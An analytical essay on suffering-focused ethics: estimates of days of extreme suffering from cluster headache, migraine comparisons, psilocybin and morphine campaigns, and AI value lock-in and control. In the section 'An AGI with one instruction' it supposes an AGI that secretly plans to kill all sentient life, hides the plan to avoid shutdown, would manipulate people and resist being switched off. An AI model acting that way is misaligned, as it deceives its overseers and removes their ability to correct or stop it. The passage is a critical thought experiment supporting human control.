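### Parra's five million days

Parra made the first serious attempt to calculate DLES for a disease. His model multiplies the number of patients by the frequency, length and intensity of their attacks. He assumed that 53 in 100,000 adults, or about 3 million people, have cluster headache in a given year. He also assumed that 20% of them have the chronic form and that 43% have access to treatment. In each simulated attack, the pain rises for 15% of the time, stays at its peak for 70% and fades for the last 15%. He drew the peak pain levels from distributions based on the diary studies.

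The average chronic patient without treatment spent 596 hours a year in pain, and the average episodic patient with treatment spent 99. Scaled up to the world, the totals were:

| Intensity of pain | Person-years per year |
|---|---|
| Any | about 74,200 |
| 7/10 or above (YLSS) | about 46,200 |
| 9/10 or above | about 13,600 |

Multiplying 13,600 by 365 gives 4,964,000, or nearly 5 million DLES a year. That is about 1.6 days per patient.

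In a later journal paper the estimate fell to about 3.1 million. Parra had updated some of the model's parameters, and he believes the main difference was the share of attacks he counted as severe. He also tried low and high values for the key inputs, which gave bounds of 0.7 million and 11 million. Such a wide range is reasonable because the diary studies differ on how often the pain reaches 9.

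### Is migraine worse?

About 1.16 billion people have migraine, and they spend around 8.5% of the year in attacks. This adds up to about 98 million person-years of attacks each year, more than 1,300 times the figure for cluster headache. Cluster headache could still be the larger problem, depending on how much more weight intense pain gets.

If the weight given to pain rises in proportion to its score, the weighted total for migraine is far larger than for cluster headache. Parra also tried an exponential scale on which each extra point multiplies the weight by about 2.7, and migraine still had the larger total. Under his assumptions about how painful migraines are, cluster headache ranked higher only when each point multiplied the weight by about six. Pain at 10 then counts roughly ten million times as much as pain at 1, whereas the central guess of some researchers who think the range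 of human pain is very wide is nearer ten thousand to one. Parra acknowledges that he picked six because it reverses the ranking. If the calculation ignores all pain below 7, slightly less than a doubling per point is enough to reverse it, but that excludes most migraine pain.

DLES could well rank migraine above cluster headache, so Parra is too quick to suggest that people who care only about pain at 9 or above can skip this argument because cluster headache clearly takes priority on their view. People spend so much more time with migraine that it would produce as many DLES as cluster headache if one migraine hour in 7,000 reached 9. In Burish's survey, 506 people who had both conditions rated cluster headache at 10, and eight of them rated migraine at 9 or above. If that share held for everyone with migraine, 18 million people would rate it that high, six times the number who have cluster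 headache, though eight people answering from memory are a poor basis for a global estimate.

The case for cluster headache is stronger when made per patient. Its extreme pain is concentrated in about 3 million people, so an effective treatment would have to reach far fewer people to prevent a given amount of agony. Parra also makes this point, which doesn't depend on any weighting.

### The line at nine

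Suppose a ministry can prevent either one day of pain at 9.0 for each of ten people or one day at 8.9 for each of a million. Under DLES, the first programme counts for ten days and the second for none. Almost anyone would choose the second, and it's hard to believe Leighton wouldn't.

But if a million people at 8.9 outweigh ten at 9, then presumably some larger number at 8.8 outweighs the million, and so on down the scale. After enough steps, a huge number of mild headaches outweighs ten people in agony. Leighton has to stop this somewhere, and the obvious place is the point where suffering becomes unbearable and the sufferer would give up life to end it. He thinks such suffering is different in kind from milder suffering, and that there's no need to rank degrees of it when setting priorities.

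A real difference in kind would explain why no number of lesser pains adds up to one unbearable pain, but a score of 9 doesn't mark that difference. OPIS's survey defined 10 as "literally unbearable", and one person's 9 may be another's 7. Duration matters too, since a patient may be able to stand pain at 8.5 for twenty minutes but be desperate by the third hour of the same pain.

DLES makes more sense if we think of it like a poverty line. A family one dollar above the line is still struggling, but it's useful to know how many families are below it. Leighton's "approximately" suggests that he has something like this in mind. The ministry would then look at YLSS as well, see about 2,740 years of severe suffering in the second programme, and use its judgement. It would also have to remember that, because DLES has a cut-off, a drug that takes patients from 9.1 to 8.9 would reduce it, while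 one that takes them from 8.9 to 2 would not.

On this reading, the metric supports giving extreme suffering strong but not absolute priority, because a large enough number of cases just below the threshold can outweigh it.

DLES also aggregates across people. Parra's 5 million days are a sum over 3 million people, in which a hundred people with one day each count the same as one person with a hundred. Leighton can accept this, since he objects to mixing intensities, not to adding across people, and his doubts about the separate self make it natural not to care whose days they are. Richard Ryder takes the opposite view. His "painism" gives priority to "the most affected victim, the maximum sufferer", which here would mean starting with untreated chronic patients.

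DLES counts a day at 9 and a day at 10 as equal, which is harder for Leighton to explain. On the steep scale that ranks cluster headache above migraine, a day at 10 is six times as bad as a day at 9. He criticises WELLBYs for ignoring where on the scale a change happens, but DLES also ignores this within the top band.

### Asking people how much they suffer

OPIS ran a pilot survey from September 2024 to March 2025 as a first step towards a numerical overview of suffering worldwide. It recruited 485 people by email and social media, partly through patient groups and Reddit. They rated their current suffering, pain, happiness and life satisfaction. They also chose, from a list of more than 110 conditions, up to three that had caused some of their worst suffering. For each of these, they estimated how much of a year they had spent at 4 or above, 7 or above and 9 or above. This produced 595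 usable answers.

The 45 people with usable answers on cluster headache reported an average of 112 DLES a year, while Parra's figures come to between one and two per patient. If the survey average held for every patient in the world, the total would be around 500 million DLES a year, a hundred times his first estimate.

Part of the gap is real, because Parra counted pain during attacks, whereas the survey asked about suffering, which includes dread of the next attack. But OPIS accepts that people probably overstated the durations, for instance by calling a whole terrible month extreme. As a check, it calculated that a mix of episodic and chronic patients with three hours of severe attacks a day would average about 17 DLES. Even that figure assumes that every attack is extreme and nobody has effective treatment. For now, the estimate depends more on how researchers ask the question than on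 what they know about the disease.

Other conditions scored surprisingly high. Thirteen people with tinnitus averaged 119 DLES, more than the cluster headache group, and nine who chose loneliness averaged 90. These samples are tiny, and the respondents had picked the condition as one of their worst, so we can infer little from them about the typical case. Still, the results suggest that physical pain is a poor guide to where extreme suffering occurs.

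The most useful result may be that people who currently had cluster headache rated their life satisfaction at 5.5 out of 10 on average, against 4.8 for the whole sample. Leighton's side can fairly conclude that a WELLBY survey would miss the agony. A critic can reply that these patients didn't think the attacks had ruined their lives as a whole. Both points seem right, and they matter for a framework that defines extreme suffering by the wish not to exist, because many patients have that wish during an attack but not the next morning.

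So far, mostly Leighton's allies use these metrics. In November 2025 Parra launched ClusterFree, an advocacy and research group with Leighton on its advisory board (*Announcing ClusterFree*). The group's web page, *The most painful condition known to medicine demands urgent action*, displays a count of "Days Lived in Extreme Suffering" for the year. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, reviewed pain relief in April 2026 and thanked Leighton for his feedback, but it continued to use WELLBYs. It noted that readers who place a very high value on preventing extreme suffering might reach different priorities.

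### Morphine and psilocybin

OPIS has campaigned on two of the clearest cases of treatable agony. One is pain at the end of life, for which it has pressed for access to morphine, including in Burkina Faso. The Happier Lives Institute reports that severe pain precedes 41% of deaths worldwide and that closing the global morphine shortfall would cost roughly $145 million a year. The institute describes OPIS as a source of technical support and useful materials for groups working on palliative care, and OPIS put the institute in touch with people hoping to start such work in Niger and Timor-Leste.

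In the institute's own calculation, relieving a dying person's pain for two weeks comes to just 0.07 WELLBYs, which illustrates Leighton's concern about the measure. But morphine is so cheap that the institute still found palliative care to be the most promising of the three areas it examined. In this case, a ministry could reach Leighton's conclusion using WELLBYs, without DLES.

The other campaign is for legal access to psilocybin, the active compound in psychedelic mushrooms, for cluster headache. Standard treatments such as oxygen and injected sumatriptan can stop attacks, but they don't work for everyone. The policy paper *Legalising access to psilocybin to end the agony of cluster headaches* (Leighton, 2020) argues that governments could help patients at little or no extra cost. In *Removing the legal barriers to treating the excruciating pain of cluster headaches*, a post on the Journal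 of Medical Ethics blog, Leighton (2020) asked governments to let doctors prescribe psilocybin and related drugs and to stop prosecuting patients who treat themselves. He also presented broader decriminalisation as an option.

Progress on legal access has been slow. In July 2023 a Canadian patient, Jody Lance, and his doctor applied for psilocybin under a special access programme. The health minister's delegate refused, partly because the drug's efficacy for cluster headache had not been established, according to Canada's Federal Court of Appeal. A federal court then found the refusal "unreasonable" and ordered the health agency to reconsider, and in 2024 Lance became the first cluster headache patient in the country to get permission, DoubleBlind reported. The Happier Lives Institute counts only Lance and 16 Swiss patients as having had legal access to psychedelics for the condition that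 year.

The delegate had a point about the evidence. Most of it comes from surveys, which people are more likely to answer if a drug has helped them. The review *Classic Psychedelics in Pain Modulation* describes one randomised trial of psilocybin with 16 participants. Attacks fell significantly in a repeat round, and Schindler (2024), in *Psilocybin pulse regimen reduces cluster headache attack frequency*, called for larger and longer studies. *A narrative exploration of psilocybin’s potential in mental health* reports a separate study of chronic patients in which attacks fell by 30% on average. That is worthwhile, but much less than the complete remissions some patients describe.

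OPIS's own small study, *Clinical treatment of cluster headache with the serotonergic indoleamine psychedelics psilocybin* (Leighton, Lau and colleagues, 2025), describes nine patients who received psychedelics or ketamine at a clinic after conventional treatments had failed. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that attacks stopped in six of the nine after psilocybin or LSD, with no significant adverse effects, and that two trials of LSD are under way. The result is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, bouts of cluster headache often end by themselves, and the lead author runs the campaign for access.

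The Happier Lives Institute calls the evidence for cluster headache treatments in general "very weak". It would rather fund research than advocacy and recommends no charity in the field. Leighton wrote in 2020 that patients should have access even if efficacy was in doubt, because the condition is so devastating and the risks are comparatively low. His argument supports ending the prosecution of desperate patients, but a donor would need much stronger evidence to choose this cause over morphine for the dying.

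## What values and controls should advanced AI have?

Leighton worries about value lock-in, in which one set of values takes hold so firmly that nobody can change it, including whoever governs the long-term future. He thinks AI could bring this about soon.

He made the case in December 2022, a month before *The Tango of Ethics* came out. His main example is a totalitarian state that uses AI to make its rule permanent, which he finds entirely plausible in Russia, China, or even the United States if events there took a bad turn. This could happen with humans still in charge, if AI helped them watch and punish people well enough that no opposition ever succeeded. The regime could then let extreme suffering continue indefinitely.

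Leighton therefore wants to start entrenching compassionate values now, and he thinks they are fairly easy to state. Extreme suffering is terrible, whoever experiences it. People have physical and emotional needs, and joyful experiences make their lives feel worthwhile. Causing harm, or concentrating it on a few, goes against strong intuitions, even when the overall outcome is better. Cooperation usually serves everyone better than conflict. He admits that there is no objectively correct procedure for turning these principles into decisions, but he doesn't think we would risk much by starting.

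### MacAskill's case for waiting

MacAskill would rather keep the question open, for centuries if necessary. In *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that people who locked in their values a hundred years ago would have got many things wrong, and that we should expect the same of ourselves. He also argues that trying to fix values by building them into an AGI could end with people permanently losing control of it. And if everyone could see that lock-in was ruled out, no country would need to race ahead of the others or skimp on safety. He took the same view in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that locking in today's best guesses could make permanent some errors we can't yet see.

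Leighton replies that we don't have centuries. Even a partial lock-in could be hard to escape, and if people may lose control of an AGI anyway, it should have good values when that happens. Four years of very fast progress in AI have strengthened his point about timing. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* says that once AIs take over the training of better AIs, each generation will reflect the character of the one before, so that moment may be the last chance to influence how animals fare in the far future.

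But the belief that lock-in is close also encourages the race MacAskill fears. If compassionate people should hurry to get their values in first, a nationalist government can reason the same way.

How much either side risks by being wrong depends on what "entrench" means. Let *p* be the probability that lock-in will come soon whatever compassionate people do. If it does, early work on values would improve the outcome by *B*. If lock-in was not otherwise coming, the same work might entrench a mistake and make the outcome worse by *C*. Early work is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. For a campaign against factory farming, which later generations could reverse, *C* might be a twentieth of *B*, so *p* would only have to exceed about 5%. For values built into a machine that nobody can alter, *C* could easily be as large as *B*, so *p* would have to exceed 50%.

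MacAskill doesn't object to the reversible kind of work. He recommends promoting general principles such as the Golden Rule, which should stay relevant for a very long time. Leighton agrees, provided the rule covers all sentient beings and puts the most urgent needs first. He is puzzled that MacAskill treats the moral status of artificial beings as an open question, because he thinks anything that can suffer obviously counts. Their main disagreement is about making values permanent. Leighton's list of principles isn't ready for that, because most people could accept it only by leaving open what to do when the principles conflict.

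### An AGI with one instruction

*The Tango of Ethics* has a section on embedding xNU+ in AGI. Leighton wrote in his 2022 outline of the idea that if an AGI does take over, it should resemble the most compassionate benevolent dictator. It would strive to eradicate extreme suffering without threatening humans or unduly limiting their liberties. The social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger, whom Leighton often cites, calls this hope messianic.

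The second half of that description is important. Suppose an AGI's only instruction were to minimise extreme suffering, and the world produced ten billion days of it a year, counting animals. Excellent pain relief and the end of factory farming might reduce that to one billion. Preventing all births would reduce it to zero once everyone now alive had died, and painlessly killing every sentient being would do so within a day.

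The AGI chooses to kill all sentient life. It keeps the plan secret, because anyone who knew would try to switch it off, and it stays running afterwards in case life evolves again. Leighton's practical argument for respecting intuitions, that people are miserable when they are violated, doesn't rule this out, because nobody would be left to be miserable. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and David Veldran (2026) list the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life among the dangers of misaligned AI. But this AGI is doing exactly what its makers told it to do, so the fault is in their instruction.

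So the "+" has to forbid killing. The AGI would then put a contraceptive in the water to prevent births. If its makers forbid that too, it can patiently exploit people's weak points to persuade them that having children is cruel. If they forbid manipulation, it can keep everyone indoors under light sedation to reduce the risk of harm. The "+" therefore has to protect people's lives, their choice to have children, their judgement and their ordinary freedom. It also has to protect their ability to switch the AGI off, which the AGI would otherwise resist because more agony would occur while it was offline.

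All of these protections are for humans. OPIS defines the "+" by human needs and desires, so an AGI that followed the definition literally could still painlessly kill all the animals in the oceans. Leighton favours helping wild animals but warns against rushing into it because humans know too little. That warning might not apply to a sufficiently capable AGI.

Writing the "+" as a set of prohibitions suits Leighton's theory, because the AGI minimises extreme suffering within limits and never adds up happiness and suffering on one scale. But prohibitions are hard to apply to risk. Suppose a vaccine would spare thousands of people an agonising disease but would kill one in ten million of those who took it. If the ban on killing is absolute, the AGI can't distribute the vaccine, and it can't do much else either, because nearly everything carries some risk of death. If the ban tolerates small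 risks, somebody has to set an exchange rate between risk of death and relief from agony, which is what Leighton separated the two levels to avoid.

A person can get by while leaving this vague, but an AGI governing billions of people would face the choice every day, and its decisions would imply a rate even if nobody had specified one.

### Machines that might suffer

Leighton also cares about AI systems, if they can suffer. He told Sentientism that intervening to prevent digital suffering might be less controversial than helping wild animals, since nobody can object that it interferes with nature. He also thinks that once digital minds that can suffer are possible, somebody will probably create them unless there is a global agreement not to.

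Effective altruists use the term "s-risks" for risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything in history. Kaj Sotala, who wrote a paper on s-risks with Lukas Gloor, discussed on a Future of Life Institute podcast why a superintelligence would be especially able to cause or prevent such suffering. One reason for concern is that software is easy to copy. A million copies of a mind in extreme pain would accumulate five million DLES in five days, about as many as Parra first estimated for all the world's cluster headache patients in a year.

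Leighton thinks the focus on astronomical numbers can mislead, because people readily agree that s-risks are unacceptable and then treat smaller amounts of extreme suffering as tolerable, although the experience is just as bad for whoever undergoes it. If we are going to plan for the whole long-term future, he says, we could be more ambitious and aim to prevent all extreme suffering, as far as possible.

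AI suffering would be very hard to count because DLES depends on people rating their own suffering, and a language model trained on human writing can produce any rating from 0 to 10 without necessarily feeling anything. Given this uncertainty, Leighton's framework offers a simple policy of not building systems that might suffer. On his view, delaying them doesn't harm the minds that might have existed, whereas a classical utilitarian who hopes to fill the galaxy with happy digital beings would count the delay as a serious loss.

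Not building AI systems that might suffer would still deprive everyone else of their benefits. If such a system could find better painkillers, for example, leaving it unbuilt would prolong the agony of patients who certainly do suffer. Leighton's rules for ranking outcomes include no agreed way to compare a small chance of agony in a million machines with certain agony in a thousand people.

### When the values are nearly right

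An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill everyone for the raw materials. That would be a catastrophe, but nobody would be left to suffer. Another AI, whose makers got almost everything right, might keep people fed and safe and never let anyone die, but measure their wellbeing by their life satisfaction. In OPIS's pilot survey, people with cluster headache reported higher life satisfaction than the sample as a whole. This AI would rate them as doing well, and it might keep them alive for centuries or populate other planets with people like them.

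For anyone who puts extreme suffering first, an AI with nearly the right values could be much worse than a paperclip maximiser. Leighton and Veldran list versions of this danger, such as AI that optimises measures that omit suffering, or that replicates lives containing severe, chronic suffering.

Making the prevention of extreme suffering an AI's central goal creates other dangers. To minimise agony, the AI needs a detailed understanding of what causes it, so if an error reversed its goal, it would know how to maximise agony. It would also be easy to blackmail. If an AI will give up anything to prevent extreme suffering, a hostile government or a rival AI can get what it wants by threatening to cause some. Leighton and Veldran mention digital suffering as a possible "conflict strategy", which works best against a target that cares a great deal about suffering.

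This doesn't show that developers should leave suffering out of an AI's values, because an indifferent AI could also cause a lot of it as a side effect. But a rule against causing extreme suffering seems safer than a goal of minimising it everywhere, since a system that merely refuses to torture has less reason to seize power and gives blackmailers less leverage. Such a rule would also do less good, and it differs quite a bit from xNU+.

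### Where an AI gets its values

Leighton gives another reason to relieve suffering today. If developers design an AGI to align itself with human values, it may infer those values from how people behave. How we treat humans and animals now could then have a "monumental effect" on the values it learns. A society that tolerates factory farms would teach the AGI that the animals in them don't matter much. Leighton says he isn't claiming that this is the most likely scenario.

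Developers have since taken a more direct approach. Anima International describes training in several stages, beginning with pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. The model learns about human conduct mostly from what people write, including both chicken recipes and exposés of chicken farms. Developers then train the model towards standards they have chosen, which some developers publish.

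OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. Broadly, a model should follow the instructions of the people and businesses that use it, within limits that OpenAI sets.

This counts against the simple version of Leighton's premise. A developer can write that animals matter long before society closes its factory farms, and persuading a company to revise a paragraph is much easier than changing what billions of people eat. But people's ordinary behaviour still influences a model through the instructions they give it. If a model does what its users ask, and a poultry company wants more birds per shed, the model will take the birds' suffering into account only as far as the developer's limits require.

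People who write rules can also share their society's blind spots. The Center for Reducing Suffering reports a "systemic exclusion" of animals' interests from AI governance. When animals appear at all, they usually appear as a resource or as part of an ecosystem.

It also matters who writes an AI's values. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, warns that many people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism and might risk human extinction for a cosmos of blissful AIs. Leighton rejects that goal because he sees no urgency in creating bliss. But the commentary also objects that the beliefs of people at AI companies are far from representative. That objection applies equally to a company that adopted xNU+, which most of the public has never heard of and many would reject.

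### Keeping control

Leighton's more recent work puts less weight on a benevolent machine and more on governments. *Compassionate Governance* (OPIS, 2025), a guide for campaigners and policymakers, argues that humanity should strive to keep control of AI. It draws on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI ethicist Nell Watson and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. The guide also recommends wider use of citizens' assemblies, a move away from first-past-the-post elections, and policies to prevent suffering in humans, animals and possibly machines.

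In *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, Leighton (2026) draws on OPIS's older campaigns as well as AI to argue that preventing suffering should be central to government. His examples range from patients dying without morphine to autonomous weapons with no off switch. He also asks how anyone can talk about compassion in a security briefing without being ridiculed. His paper with Veldran, from the same month, recommends that policymakers and developers make suffering prevention a priority in AI governance, assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep responsible human control over them, and cooperate internationally around compassionate values.

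This doesn't obviously fit with early entrenchment. People who control an AI can change its values, including for the worse. Leighton and Veldran's own examples of human misuse include governments using AI for repression and companies using it to optimise factory farming, and in those cases humans remain in control of the AI. An AI whose compassionate values nobody could change would refuse such orders, but it would also refuse to let anyone correct its mistakes.

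The two aims are compatible if the entrenching happens in human institutions and the machines stay correctable. Germany's post-war constitution is a partial model. It forbids any amendment that would weaken its guarantee of human dignity, and the constitutional court enforces the ban, but Germans could still replace the whole constitution. A treaty against causing extreme suffering through AI could work similarly. Leighton now seems to lean toward this approach, since he told Sentientism that the strongest safeguard is compassionate governance worldwide and that the problem isn't simply technological.

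It also brings him closer to MacAskill. Leighton and Veldran warn that aligning AI with society's current values could preserve our "present moral blind spots" and even lock them in, which is very nearly MacAskill's case for waiting. The remaining difference is that MacAskill worries most about errors we haven't discovered, while Leighton thinks we already know the worst one. He may well be right, which is a good reason to correct that error, but it hardly justifies making everything else permanent.

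Institutions that people can change offer no guarantee. A later government could leave the treaty, and a totalitarian one would. Leighton originally feared a regime that locks in cruelty while everyone else is still deliberating, and citizens' assemblies give little protection against that. Stopping such a regime would require enforceable limits on what any state can do with AI, and governments that don't share his ethics would have to agree to them.

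The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Vinding co-founded, has a proposal that may suit those governments better. The Center's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* (2026) shares Leighton's concern that AI could increase suffering by enabling misuse, intensifying conflict and concentrating power. Leighton wants governments to make preventing intense suffering their overriding aim, whereas the Center proposes a field of research that focuses on suffering, "though not necessarily exclusively". Its researchers would compare problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are. They would also study how to change policies that governments already favour for other reasons, such as security or economic stability, so that those policies reduce suffering too.

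An official could use that work without accepting xNU+, because nearly every moral theory treats suffering as important. However, it leaves open what to do when reducing suffering conflicts with security or growth. Leighton has an answer for cases of extreme suffering, but he still has to persuade governments to accept it.
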